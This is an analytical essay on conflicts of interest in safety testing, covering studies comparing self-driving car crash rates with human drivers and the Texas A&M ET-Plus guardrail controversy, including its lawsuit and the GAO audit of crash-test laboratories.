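The table shows crashes per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes narrowed the gap by about a third in both studies but did not reverse it in either. The result reversed only when Virginia Tech also excluded minor crashes.

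### Four crashes

Blanco, Atwood and colleagues report in *Safety on City Streets*, a slide presentation of the study, that Google's cars had been in two Level 1, two Level 2 and seven Level 3 crashes. The rate of 3.2 is therefore based on four crashes, those at Levels 1 and 2.

Four is a small number to build a rate on, because crashes are partly a matter of luck. The usual way to express this is to treat crashes as rare independent events, which follow a Poisson distribution, and ask which underlying averages could plausibly have produced the count. For a count of four, the 95% interval runs from 1.09 to 10.24 crashes. The lower end is the average at which four or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average at which four or fewer would. Google's rate of 8.7 for 11 crashes implies about 1.26 million miles, so:

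1.09 / 1.26 ≈ 0.9 and 10.24 / 1.26 ≈ 8.1 crashes per million miles

The human figure of 4.2 is in the middle of that range. At that rate, human drivers would have had 5.3 crashes over the same distance, about one more than Google's cars had. Cars exactly as crash-prone as human drivers would have had four or fewer crashes nearly 40% of the time. If the true rates were 3.2 and 4.2, Google would have needed roughly 50 crashes, or some 16 million miles, for the interval to exclude the human rate.

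The result also depended on how the reviewers graded individual crashes. If they had graded two of the seven minor crashes one level higher, Google's rate would have been about 4.7, and the main finding would have reversed.

Blanco and colleagues listed among the main conclusions on their slides that Google's rate of reportable crashes was "not different" from the estimated national rate. VTTI also warned in its summary that there was "too much uncertainty" to conclude with strong confidence that the cars had fewer severe crashes. The university's press office nevertheless presented the severe-crash result as favorable to the sponsor's product.

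Schoettle and Sivak declined to rule out that self-driving cars crashed less than human drivers, because their interval for self-driving cars, 4.5 to 16.3 crashes per million miles, overlapped the human one, 3.5 to 4.7. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. If human drivers crash 4.1 times per million miles, the probability of 11 or more crashes in 1.2 million miles is only a little over 1%. The gap was therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and a mismatch between what the two rates measured was a much better explanation.

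### Whether the adjustments were fair

Adding unreported human crashes was clearly right, and the Michigan researchers did it without prompting from Google. The size of the correction is open to doubt. Blanco and colleagues listed a low estimate, in which 15% of injury crashes and 35% of property-damage crashes go unreported, and a high one, with 72% and 93%. Applied to the national totals, these give about 2.8 and 21 crashes per million miles. At the low estimate, human drivers again have a lower crash rate than Google's cars. The team considered the low figures an underestimate and the high ones an overestimate, and it chose the middle estimate, which other researchers cite most often. That choice was reasonable, and the Michigan team had made the same one without Google's money.

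Dropping minor crashes was also right in principle, because a light bump at a traffic light seldom appears in records of human driving. But it favoured Google, because the national estimate also counts crashes that drivers never reported, and some of those were probably as minor as the ones the team removed from Google's record.

Neither team corrected a further mismatch that worked against Google. Their human rate counts a two-car crash once, while a self-driving fleet's rate counts the vehicles involved. Cruise later made this point about the national figure and estimated 1.8 vehicles per crash. As a rough guide, multiplying by 1.8 raises the adjusted human rate from about 4.2 to about 7.5. Virginia Tech's comparison would then favour Google more strongly, though 7.5 is still inside the interval for four crashes. The Michigan gap would shrink to 9.1 against about 7.4, which chance could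 easily explain.

The fairest comparison in the Virginia Tech study is probably the one that got the least attention, in which the team graded Google's crashes and the SHRP 2 crashes on the same scale. The SHRP 2 volunteers had 299 crashes at Levels 1 and 2, or 8.8 per million miles, before the team corrected for their ages. Google's rate was lower, at 3.2, but its cars drove mostly on local streets in Mountain View, California, while the volunteers drove on all kinds of roads.

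The team found a statistically significant difference in minor crashes, which VTTI called part of a "powerful finding". That result deserved more caution. The SHRP 2 drivers had 18.6 minor crashes per million miles against 5.5 for Google's cars, but about 60% of the drivers' minor crashes were road departures. Level 3 also includes curb strikes that carried some risk, though not harmless ones such as clipping a curb in a tight turn. All 11 of Google's crashes involved another vehicle. Google's cars may never have left the road or hit a curb dangerously, or they may have done so without anyone filing a crash report. Without the road departures, the human rate falls to about 7.4, which would no longer differ significantly from Google's 5.5, a rate based on seven crashes.

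Both teams also found that none of the self-driving cars had been at fault. Eight of the 11 crashes were rear-end collisions, in which the driver behind is usually legally at fault. A car that brakes unexpectedly can make such collisions more likely without being legally at fault. Schoettle told Government Technology that people in Mountain View preferred to get in front of Google's cars because they feared the cars might stop unexpectedly. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, found that such collisions made up 73% of crashes involving California's automated vehicles generally.

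Virginia Tech's method was better than a plain comparison with police figures, and one of its remaining errors made Google, the sponsor, look worse. Google's money did not make the study unsound, but it paid for the further adjustment that made the company look good, using evidence that only Google held. The Michigan researchers could not have graded the crashes because they had no video from Google.

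### The Cruise benchmark

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, had researchers measure human driving in its home city, San Francisco. Between 2016 and 2018, UMTRI and VTTI collected data on 5.6 million miles of driving there by people who worked for ride-hailing services. They left out some faster roads, such as those with speed limits above 35 mph. UMTRI ran the larger fleet, with cars owned by Maven, a General Motors subsidiary. VTTI ran a smaller fleet of Maven's cars and drivers' own cars, with more precise instruments. Some cars were in both fleets, so the researchers could check how many crashes each set of instruments missed.

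UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* gives the reasons for this design. Crash rates differ between motorways and city streets, and national data show in some detail where crashes happen but not where people drive. They also leave out crashes not reported to the police. A benchmark for a robotaxi in a dense, slow city therefore needs drivers doing similar work in the same place, and the researchers limited the area to the zone where Cruise first planned to operate. These are good reasons, and they address the main weakness of the 2015 and 2016 comparisons, which compared a fleet from one Californian town with the whole country. The same UMTRI page directs readers to a Cruise vice president's comments on the "groundbreaking" work.

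The resulting white paper put the human rate at 64.9 crashes per million miles. That is more than 15 times Virginia Tech's figure of 4.2, mostly because the instruments picked up minor knocks that no one would report.

On 27 September 2023, Cruise issued a release that presented the universities' work alongside its own claims. Cruise (2023) estimated that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than the ride-hail drivers, 94% fewer as the main contributor and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. In the release, Carol Flannagan, the UMTRI professor who led the white paper, spoke only about the benchmark and acknowledged support from General Motors and Cruise, but a quick reader could think she was endorsing the percentages.

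Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* makes it possible to tell the two kinds of work apart.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 64.9 human crashes per million miles | The white paper by UMTRI and its partners | Crashes in both fleets, combined by a statistical model that Cruise developed |
| 11.76 human crashes per million miles with a meaningful risk of injury | Cruise | 66 crashes that the two fleets recorded |
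| 32.45 human crashes per million miles as main contributor | Cruise | Half of 64.9, on the assumption that each driver in a two-car crash is equally likely to be responsible |
| 65%, 94% and 74% fewer | Cruise | Cruise's own crash records over one million driverless miles |

The universities' crash rate depended partly on Cruise, because they used the company's model to correct for missed crashes. The correction matters most for minor crashes, which make up about four-fifths of the 64.9 benchmark and for which the two fleets' results differed. The instruments gave consistent results for the more serious crashes, so 11.76 is probably the more reliable benchmark.

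The company's side of the comparison had less data. Its percentages imply about 23 collisions in all, including two in which its cars were the main contributor and three with a meaningful risk of injury. With only three crashes in that last group, the 95% interval for the claimed reduction runs from 25% to 95%. The interval for the claimed reduction in all collisions is narrower, from 47% to 78%.

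Those 23 collisions were among 36 that Cruise (2023) referred to in an earlier post on its first million driverless miles. The company explained there that its sensors register even a light tap, and that it had matched its detection threshold to the one in the human data. That is a legitimate step, much like Virginia Tech's in 2016, but here the company applied it to its own record. With all 36 collisions included, the reduction would be about 45%.

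That earlier post claimed 54% fewer collisions than human drivers, using a rough human rate of one crash in fewer than 20,000 miles. The new figure of 65% seems to involve no new driving. The same 23 collisions are consistent with both percentages, and the improvement came from a higher benchmark crash rate for human drivers.

### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the release of the method and a location-specific benchmark but objected to the conclusions drawn from it. The comparison drivers were ride-hail drivers in leased cars. Most were men, and almost a third were under 30. In his view, Cruise had shown at most that its cars did better than young men driving rented cars for Uber or Lyft.

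Cruise could reply that its service would replace exactly these drivers. Passengers choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber might reasonably want that comparison, and Koopman accepted it for that purpose. The comparison does not suit a city deciding whether robotaxis will make its streets safer overall, because robotaxis may also replace trips by older drivers in their own cars.

Koopman also pointed out that the researchers had not controlled for weather, time of day or congestion, and that the white paper had not been peer-reviewed. The time gap is a further concern, because the ride-hail data ended in 2018 and Cruise's driverless miles began in 2021, after the pandemic had changed traffic.

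He also said Cruise had too little data to draw conclusions about injuries, and far too little to draw any about deaths, which happen about once in 100 million miles in San Francisco. He called the emphasis on fault a distraction, because a good driver also avoids crashes that would have been someone else's fault. Cruise's handling of fault was also lopsided. The company examined each of its own collisions to decide who had contributed most, but assumed that human drivers were the main contributors in half of theirs.

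### The crash of 2 October 2023

Five days after the release, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably added to her injuries. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month. NHTSA later announced a consent order with the company because it had not fully reported the crash. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe the crash as one of two that shut down an automated-driving programme by destroying public confidence.

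This crash illustrates how little a count of collisions can capture. It became notorious for the harm the car caused after the first impact, but a tally of each crash's main contributor might have attributed the whole event to the other driver. A single crash cannot refute a crash rate, however, and this one does not show a flaw in the universities' estimate of how often ride-hail drivers crash.

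The consent order matters more for the comparison. The universities had vouched for the human benchmark, but the public had to trust Cruise to count and classify its own collisions, and regulators then found that it had not fully reported a serious one. This does not prove that the earlier count of 23 was wrong, but the universities' work on the benchmark could not verify that count.

### Waymo's papers and the federal crash reports

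Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now relies less on a university's name. Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and Waymo staff compare those public reports with state records of human crashes in papers for the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. It found 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for Waymo, 55% fewer than the 4.68 for human drivers. Kusano and colleagues advised caution about the comparison that included minor damage, because the human benchmark there was too imprecise.

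Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo has kept updating the figures since. In June 2026 it reported that, over more than 220 million miles, there were 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury (Waymo, 2026).

These papers involve a very direct conflict of interest, but anyone can download the federal crash reports and redo much of the work. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did so for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The institute, a research body funded by American car insurers, paid for their study.

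The researchers began with 1,692 federal records of automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not actual crashes, which left 736. Two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the vehicle. They judged that 22% would have been reported, including the cases they marked "maybe".

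Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. In San Francisco it was only 35% lower, but that figure is based on 25 crashes, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. In Austin, where Waymo had two crashes, its rate was about the same as the human one.

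Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles, which is well above the human rate. As in 2016 with Google's 11 crashes, the comparison reverses when minor crashes are left out. Here, though, people Waymo did not pay judged which crashes to leave out, and the sample is large enough to estimate how many they would have had to misjudge. Waymo would be level with human drivers only if they were wrong about roughly 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, or 45%. Federal records noted police involvement in only 16% of the crashes that they marked as not reportable.

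Eric Teoh, the lead author, told Claims Journal (2026) that it was fair to credit Waymo with "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate". The paper adds that a lower rate than the human average does not make a vehicle safe, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Goodall (2021) had made the same objection in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but almost half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

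Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used the same federal files to estimate that effect. He compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, which requires no mileage data and so let him include every company that reports. Among comparable crashes, 65.6% of those of human-driven vehicles involved an injury, compared with 28.1% of those of automated vehicles. The share rose to 43.8% for automated vehicles carrying passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. He also found that in rear-end collisions, automated vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

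### What outsiders can check

The federal files have their own weaknesses. The companies write the crash descriptions, and Jang's work showed how this can skew an analysis. When he used a language model to determine from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other, it identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded point of contact showed that it was. The model's answers reflected the companies' framing of events, so Jang relied on the coded fields for that result. IIHS researchers, who worked from the same descriptions, found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all of them, and a few completely.

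Crash counts also mean little without the distance driven, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, because a busier fleet has more chances to crash. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, so the IIHS study depends on the company for the mileage in its crash rates. For Cruise, IIHS counted 41 driverless crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported, 38 of them in 2023, but had no mileage to calculate a rate. The 2023 benchmark does not supply it, because it covers only human drivers.

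Researchers with and without company funding also work together. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS wrote a checklist for crash-rate studies with Flannagan, who led the Cruise benchmark, and with Kusano and Scanlon of Waymo. Shared standards are useful, and there are few specialists to write them, but this means that IIHS has separate funding while drawing on the same circle of experts.

Public data have done more for Waymo's credibility than a university's name did for Google or Cruise. Even with Virginia Tech involved in 2016, outsiders could not regrade the four crashes that mattered, because the video belonged to Google. In 2023 the universities produced a careful benchmark, and Cruise used their authority to support a claim about its own cars that they had not tested. Waymo's staff had no university partner on their two papers, but an insurer-funded institute has gone through the same crash reports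 and reached a similar answer.

A university could still add data that federal files lack, such as measurements of the minor crashes that human drivers never report. UMTRI and VTTI had them in San Francisco. The data would carry more weight if the researchers, not the company, built the model and applied the same threshold to human drivers and self-driving cars.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. According to the article, reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable. It recommends a federal requirement to report monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

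## Texas A&M and the ET-Plus guardrail

Engineers at Texas A&M University invented the ET-Plus, a steel head on the end of a highway guardrail. They licensed it to its manufacturer, Trinity Industries of Dallas, earned royalties on its sales, and ran the crash tests that federal officials relied on to approve it.

A guardrail with a blunt end can spear a car that hits it head-on. Engineers tried burying the ends, but a buried end can act as a ramp and roll a car over. In the 1980s the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, part of the university system, designed a head for the end of the rail. A car that hits the head pushes it along the rail, and the head absorbs some of the car's energy by flattening the steel and bending it away from the car. If the car hits at an angle, the rail folds like a hinge, the head swings aside and the car passes through, which engineers call gating. According to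 the institute's *ET Plus Development History* (2014), the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which subsidises state roads, accepted the original model, the ET-2000, in 1989. Two years later its developers won a safety award from the head of the agency.

The ET-Plus followed, with a lighter head and a larger impact plate to suit pickup trucks. Trinity held an exclusive licence and built the device to the institute's design. Researchers at the institute made "millions in royalties" from its sales, according to Transport Topics' *Guardrail Review Revamped by Federal Highway Administration*. No exact figure seems to be public. An expert witness later estimated that the federal government had reimbursed states for $218 million of ET-Plus units between March 2006 and the end of 2013. Even a 1% royalty on that sum would be more than $2 million.

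FHWA's approval mattered to sales because states expected to claim back part of the cost of approved devices. The tests followed NCHRP Report 350, a 1993 national standard. According to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2014), the standard recommended up to seven crash tests for a device of this kind, four of them into the end of the rail. The institute ran only one of these on the new ET-Plus, with a 4,400-pound pickup at 62 mph. FHWA relied on the ET-2000's results for the rest because both models flattened the rail in the same way. It approved the ET-Plus in January 2000.

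### The narrower channel

Steel guides on the back of the head keep it lined up with the rail. On the first ET-Plus, the channel between them was five inches wide. The institute says its engineers noticed that the rail had more room than it needed and recommended that Trinity narrow the channel to four inches.

Evidence from a later trial suggests that Trinity also wanted the change to save money. In a November 2004 email, Steven Brown, a Trinity vice-president, estimated that the narrower channel would save $2 a head, or $50,000 a year. He wrote that if the institute agreed, Trinity could "make this change with no announcement". He also mentioned possible improvements to the product, so saving money may not have been the only motive. Engineers at the institute replied that the new head "should work fine" and agreed to try it in a crash test already planned for May 2005.

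That test sent a small car head-on into an ET-Plus on a 31-inch guardrail, a taller rail meant for roads with more SUVs. The institute's report to FHWA discussed the taller rail but not the narrower channel. Trinity says it sent the institute a detailed drawing of the new head for the report, and both organisations say the institute left it out by mistake. FHWA approved the 31-inch system on 2 September 2005 without knowing about the narrower channel. An agency official who later studied the test video concluded that the car had hit a four-inch head.

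The omission left the institute to decide whether the new head needed more tests. Witnesses from Trinity and the institute agreed that the institute decided which design changes needed a crash test before sale. Under Report 350, engineers should repeat a test when there is "reasonable uncertainty regarding the effect the change will have". Roger Bligh, an engineering professor at the institute, testified that he had no uncertainty, and his colleague Dr Buth saw no need to repeat the pickup test. The people making this judgment therefore worked for an organisation that stood to earn money if sales continued without delay.

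They had little research to support their confidence. Trinity's president, Gregory Mitchell, testified that he knew of no field study or computer analysis behind the change. Bligh said he had seen the rail wobble in the wider channel but had not tested for it, according to *Trinity ET-Plus Test Replicates Field Failures* by Safety Research & Strategies, a product-safety firm that campaigned against the device. Around 2016 a full-scale crash test cost about $55,000, more than Trinity expected the change to save in a year.

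The institute ran two more small-car tests of the four-inch head in 2010, and both passed. FHWA received the reports only in February 2012, a month after a critic told the agency about the change. The institute says it had no duty to submit them earlier.

### The whistleblower suit

The critic, Joshua Harman, had installed Trinity's guardrails and made competing end pieces until his businesses failed. Trinity had sued him for patent infringement and defamation. Harman visited crash sites, collected six to eight heads and identified five changes, the most important being the narrower channel. He argued that the rail jammed in this channel, folded over and speared cars.

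In March 2012 Harman sued Trinity, but not the university, under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and share in the proceeds. The Justice Department declined to join the case. In June 2014, shortly before the trial, FHWA confirmed in a memorandum that the ET-Plus had been continuously eligible for federal money since 2005.

The judge declared a mistrial in July 2014 because of misconduct by both sides. In October a second jury found that Trinity had defrauded the government of $175 million. That is roughly the $218 million of reimbursements minus $43 million, the estimated scrap value of the heads. The law triples such damages and adds a penalty for each false claim, here 16,771 claims at what works out as $8,250 each:

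3 × $175,000,000 + 16,771 × $8,250 = $663,360,750

The judge entered that sum in June 2015, along with $19 million for Harman's legal costs.

Harman's lawyers emphasized five crash tests that the ET-Plus head had failed at the institute, which FHWA had not seen. Bligh explained that the tests involved an experimental guardrail that flared away from the road, whereas highway departments install the ET-Plus parallel to it. The institute had dropped the project and did not normally send FHWA the results of experiments.

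Dean Sicking, an engineering professor at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and the lead designer of the ET-2000, thought the tests were relevant. The experimental rail veered four feet over its last 50 feet, an angle of about 4.5 degrees. He thought hitting it head-on was equivalent to hitting an ordinary ET-Plus at that shallow angle, which he believed was how the deadly crashes happened. Bligh considered the geometry too different for that comparison. Report 350 did not require a shallow-angle test that could have resolved the disagreement.

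### The tests in San Antonio

The day after the verdict, FHWA gave Trinity ten days to plan new crash tests at a laboratory with no financial interest in the device (Claims Journal, 2014). The agency excluded the Texas A&M institute and any other laboratory that had tested the ET-Plus before. Trinity chose the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio, which ran eight tests in December 2014 and January 2015, four on 27¾-inch rails and four on 31-inch rails.

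The Federal Highway Administration's *Retesting of the ET-Plus* describes several precautions. The heads came from the stock of California's highway department, so Trinity could not supply specially made ones. FHWA staff checked the set-up and watched every test, as did engineers from several states. The agency also brought in Clay Gabler of Virginia Tech to assess the laboratory and the results. The laboratory, the agency and Gabler judged the tests separately, and all three concluded that the ET-Plus had passed. FHWA then published the results and the videos.

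The last test, with a small car and a 31-inch rail, was contentious because the rail folded and dented the car's door. Sean Kane, a safety campaigner and one of the earliest critics of the ET-Plus, called the result "clearly a fail", according to Claims Journal (2015). To decide whether the dent could have injured someone, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) and NHTSA looked at injuries in hundreds of real crashes with similar door damage. *FHWA Releases Results and Analysis of the Second Set of Crash Tests* (2015) concluded that the device met the criteria. This was still a judgement call, but people outside the institute made it, and the video was public.

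FHWA and the state highway departments also measured more than 1,000 installed heads. Sicking said he had found another, undisclosed version in Alabama, but the measurements did not support his claim, and the heads tested in San Antonio matched those on the roads.

The new tests did not settle whether the ET-Plus was safe in ordinary use. They followed the 1993 standard, although a stricter one, the Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware (MASH), had existed since 2009. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut called the test plan "woefully inadequate". None of the eight tests covered the shallow angles that worried Sicking.

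### The critics' own interests

In a University of Alabama at Birmingham study of crash records, Kevin Schrum found that the ET-Plus was 2.86 times as likely as the ET-2000 to be involved in a death and 1.36 times as likely to be involved in a serious injury, according to the Dallas Observer. Kane's non-profit group, The Safety Institute, released the final report on 28 October 2014, eight days after the verdict.

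According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Peer Review of Report* (2015), the agency had four outside experts review Schrum's study after checking that they had no conflicts of interest. All four considered the findings questionable or invalid. They objected to how Schrum selected crashes and to his use of only fatal and severe ones. Those data leave out drivers who hit a terminal and walked away, so they cannot show how often each model works.

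The Alabama critics had interests of their own. Bloomberg reported that Sicking had earned millions in royalties on the ET-2000, helped develop a competitor to the ET-Plus and worked as a paid consultant against Trinity in the lawsuit. The ET-2000 performed better than the ET-Plus in Schrum's study. A 2013 article by Martin in the university's magazine credited Sicking with the SKT 350, a guardrail terminal, and appeared beside a video supplied by Road Systems, a rival of Trinity. Sicking's company, Sicking Safety Systems, now promotes its own newer terminal and lists Schrum as a senior engineer. It is unclear whether Schrum had any tie to the company in 2014, or whether Sicking earned royalties on the SKT 350.

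Because of these interests, a highway official seeking expert advice had to choose between an institute that earned royalties on the ET-Plus and a professor who had designed its rivals. The interests do not make Sicking's argument about shallow angles wrong.

In September 2015, a joint task force of federal and state officials reported on crashes involving the ET-Plus and similar devices, including the SKT. The Federal Highway Administration warned that the available crashes were not a representative sample, so the task force could not say which terminal was safest or how often each one failed. The task force did find that the problems also occurred with devices other than the ET-Plus (Carrier Management, 2015). This gave some support to Sicking's concern about shallow angles, but the concern also applied to his own designs.

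### Virginia's tests and the institute's reply

Virginia, which was in litigation with Trinity, commissioned six tests of its own at KARCO, a crash-test laboratory in California. Four broadly followed the crash types in Report 350. In the other two, a pickup and a small car hit the terminal at five degrees, close to the angle Sicking had described. The pickup rolled over. State officials said the device had "failed miserably". They also said the tests were about highway safety and had nothing to do with the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal.

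The institute sent an expert to watch the tests. In October 2015 its director, Dennis Christiansen, wrote to Virginia's highway commissioner to reject the results. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2015) made these main objections:

- Virginia set the posts in soft soil, although Report 350 specifies the type of soil and how to compact it.
- The pickups had lost their tailgates, rear bumpers, fuel tanks and exhaust systems, so they rode high and balanced differently.
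- The sensors sat on thin sheet metal, which can distort readings.
- Neither five-degree test was part of Report 350, and nobody had put rival devices through them.
- The pickup passed through the terminal and rolled over only after it hit the back of the guardrail, more than 100 feet further on.

The objections about soil and trucks are serious, because the choice of either could make any terminal look worse. The explanation of the rollover is plausible too, and an outsider could check it against the video. But Christiansen went too far in dismissing any result from outside the standard as "meaningless". The joint task force had found a month earlier that Report 350 did not fully cover side and shallow-angle impacts. In his letter, Christiansen cited the task force's view that the ET-Plus needed no further tests, but he left out its finding about Report 350.

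He also did not mention that the institute had invented the device and earned royalties on it. Virginia's commissioner no doubt knew this, but a member of the public reading the letter could have mistaken it for a neutral expert opinion. Virginia also had a stake, since a bad result would have helped it in court. Neither side offered an arrangement like the one FHWA had used in San Antonio, with an outside judge both could accept.

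### The 2017 appeal

In September 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the $663 million judgment. Judge Higginbotham (2017), in *United States of America, ex rel., Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries Inc*, based the decision on materiality, one element of fraud. A false statement is material if it tends to influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court had held in 2016 that if the government pays a supplier despite knowing it has broken a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

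By June 2014 FHWA knew about the narrower channel and the related changes, largely because Harman had told it. The agency had measured and photographed the heads he brought in. It still confirmed that the ET-Plus was eligible, and it kept reimbursing states after the verdict. The court concluded that any misstatement by Trinity could not have been material. It also ruled the five failed tests irrelevant because they concerned a different system that was not on the market.

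The judges did not decide whether Trinity's certificates of compliance were false, whether the company knew it, or whether the ET-Plus was safe. Higginbotham hinted that Trinity had the better case on the first two questions. He accepted that the device's safety was debatable and held that the choice belonged to the government, not to a jury.

The court also gave Harman's financial interests more weight than the institute's. Higginbotham wrote that Harman's past as a competitor "may raise an eyebrow". An investment manager had told potential backers that a recall of Trinity's heads would create a billion-dollar opportunity for Harman's company, and at least three of the features Harman criticised appeared in his own planned product. But Higginbotham treated the institute's approval of the change as evidence that Trinity had acted in good faith, and he did not discuss the royalties the institute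 earned from Trinity's sales.

### What auditors found at the nine laboratories

Like Texas A&M, the University of Nebraska tested a guardrail terminal developed there. Pfeifer, Sicking and Rohde reported on the tests, which a steel company sponsored. At the request of Blumenthal and other members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, examined the whole testing system. GAO's *Highway Safety* (2016) covers all nine accredited American laboratories that crash-tested roadside devices for FHWA. Because of the litigation, the auditors did not look into crashes involving the ET-Plus.

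| Who runs the laboratory | Number | Can it test its parent's own designs? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operators | 3 | No |
| Companies that also develop roadside devices | 2 | Yes |
| Universities (Texas A&M, Nebraska and Penn State) | 3 | Yes |
| A state transport department | 1 | Yes |

Of the six laboratories that could test devices designed by their parent organizations, only two told GAO that they kept the designer from judging the result, and only one of those had the rule in writing. That laboratory appointed someone with no part in the design to decide whether a device had passed. The other four laboratories cited general conflict-of-interest policies. GAO did not say which laboratory had which rule, so its findings do not show how Texas A&M handled the problem.

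The tests themselves impressed the auditors. Each laboratory's sample report was detailed enough for an outsider to follow what had happened and how the staff had interpreted it. But the laboratories supplied these samples, so they may have picked good ones.

Laboratories still had to use their judgement in choosing which tests to run and in deciding whether a device passed. Each test cost about $55,000, or $385,000 for a full set of seven, so developers of modified devices had reason to repeat as few as possible. Five of the nine laboratories said they usually recommended the full set. On passing or failing a device, eight laboratories said that at least a small minority of tests needed professional judgement, and one put the share as high as 30%. Six named damage to the space around the occupants as the main source of doubt. Staff at one laboratory, for example, called it a failure when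 a post cut holes in a vehicle's floor, although they thought the standard did not settle the question.

FHWA did little to check these judgements. Its staff looked at reports, photographs and videos, but the agency wrote in its approval letters that it was relying on the laboratory's assessment. GAO read ten of the agency's files from 2005 to 2015 and could not tell why officials had approved the devices. In three cases the laboratory had skipped some tests and nobody had recorded a reason.

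States relied heavily on the letters. Of the 38 states that kept lists of approved products, 32 said that every device on the list had a letter. GAO found that by 2016 neither a letter nor a crash test was a legal condition of federal funding, although many state and federal officials thought they were. A highway department buying a university's invention could therefore be relying on a letter based on that university's own tests.

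GAO did not assess the ET-Plus, so it did not determine whether the device was unsafe. It found that hardly anyone knew how well such devices worked once installed. Researchers had published only 14 formal evaluations of devices on real roads since 1993, and only six of 44 states had carried out any in the previous ten years. After GAO published its report, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wrongly said in a statement from his office (2016) that GAO had revealed the agency's "failure to detect tens of thousands of unsafe guardrails".

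### What accreditation asks for

FHWA accepted tests only from laboratories accredited under ISO 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditors visit at least once a year and check equipment, calibration, staff competence and records. In 2016, the standard also required laboratories to identify conflicts of interest and have policies to protect staff from undue pressure. The accreditors told GAO that laboratories usually met this requirement with a written policy and an organisation chart in which testers did not report to people with a competing interest.

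The standard had to suit laboratories of every kind, so it did not say whether an inventor could help run the test or decide the result. The laboratories disagreed about what it allowed. Four would advise a developer on redesigning a device that had failed, but five would not, and one of those five believed the standard prohibited it. One accreditor admitted that it was hard to tell what a laboratory tied to a manufacturer had to do to satisfy the rule.

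ISO 17025 treats a pass or fail as an opinion rather than a measurement, and laboratories must label it as an opinion. An accreditor told GAO that it would prefer laboratories to report only the data and let a third party apply the criteria. One laboratory also preferred not to decide whether devices passed, but FHWA required it to. Accreditation can therefore give a highway department confidence in measurements such as a vehicle's speed or the damage to its door, but much less confidence that a device is safe enough.

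### Programmes that take the decision away from the laboratory

Other federal agencies had already dealt with this problem. NHTSA lets manufacturers certify their own cars but checks some models itself. It buys them from dealers, sends them to laboratories it has chosen and decides from the raw data whether they comply. Officials said they would not use a manufacturer's laboratory. The agency awards its five-star safety ratings the same way.

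The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Energy Star, a voluntary label for efficient products, and once let manufacturers vouch for their own products. The Government Accountability Office exposed the weakness by submitting fictitious products for certification. The EPA now requires tests at laboratories it recognises, and separate certification bodies decide whether a product passes. These bodies also retest a sample of products each year, including some bought off the shelf.

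| Test | Where the item comes from | Who tests it | Who decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-Plus, 2005 | Trinity makes a prototype | The institute that invented it | The institute |
| ET-Plus, 2014–2015 | FHWA takes heads from a state's stock | An outside laboratory that Trinity chose under FHWA's conditions | The laboratory, FHWA and an outside expert, separately |
| NHTSA compliance tests and star ratings | NHTSA buys cars from dealers | A laboratory NHTSA chose | NHTSA |
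| Energy Star | Manufacturers submit products, and certification bodies also check samples | A laboratory the EPA recognises | The certification body |

Buying from dealers or taking heads from a state's stock prevents a manufacturer from preparing a special sample. Having an outsider decide the result guards against the laboratory's own interest. Neither precaution would reveal a fault that the standard doesn't test for, such as a failure at a shallow angle.

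For guardrails, having an outside party judge the test results would probably be the easier reform. It needs no additional crash tests, and GAO had found the laboratories' reports detailed enough for someone else to interpret. FHWA officials told GAO that they favoured some form of third-party review but weren't sure they had the staff, expertise or legal power to do it themselves.

### Disclosure since 2015 and the unfinished reforms

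By then FHWA had chosen a weaker measure, announcing in May 2015 that manufacturers and laboratories would have to disclose all financial interests (*FHWA Announces Changes to Improve Roadside Safety Hardware*, 2015). Kane thought this probably would not have happened without the ET-Plus controversy. But officials told GAO that a declared interest would not affect whether a device got its letter, though they might publish the declaration with the letter.

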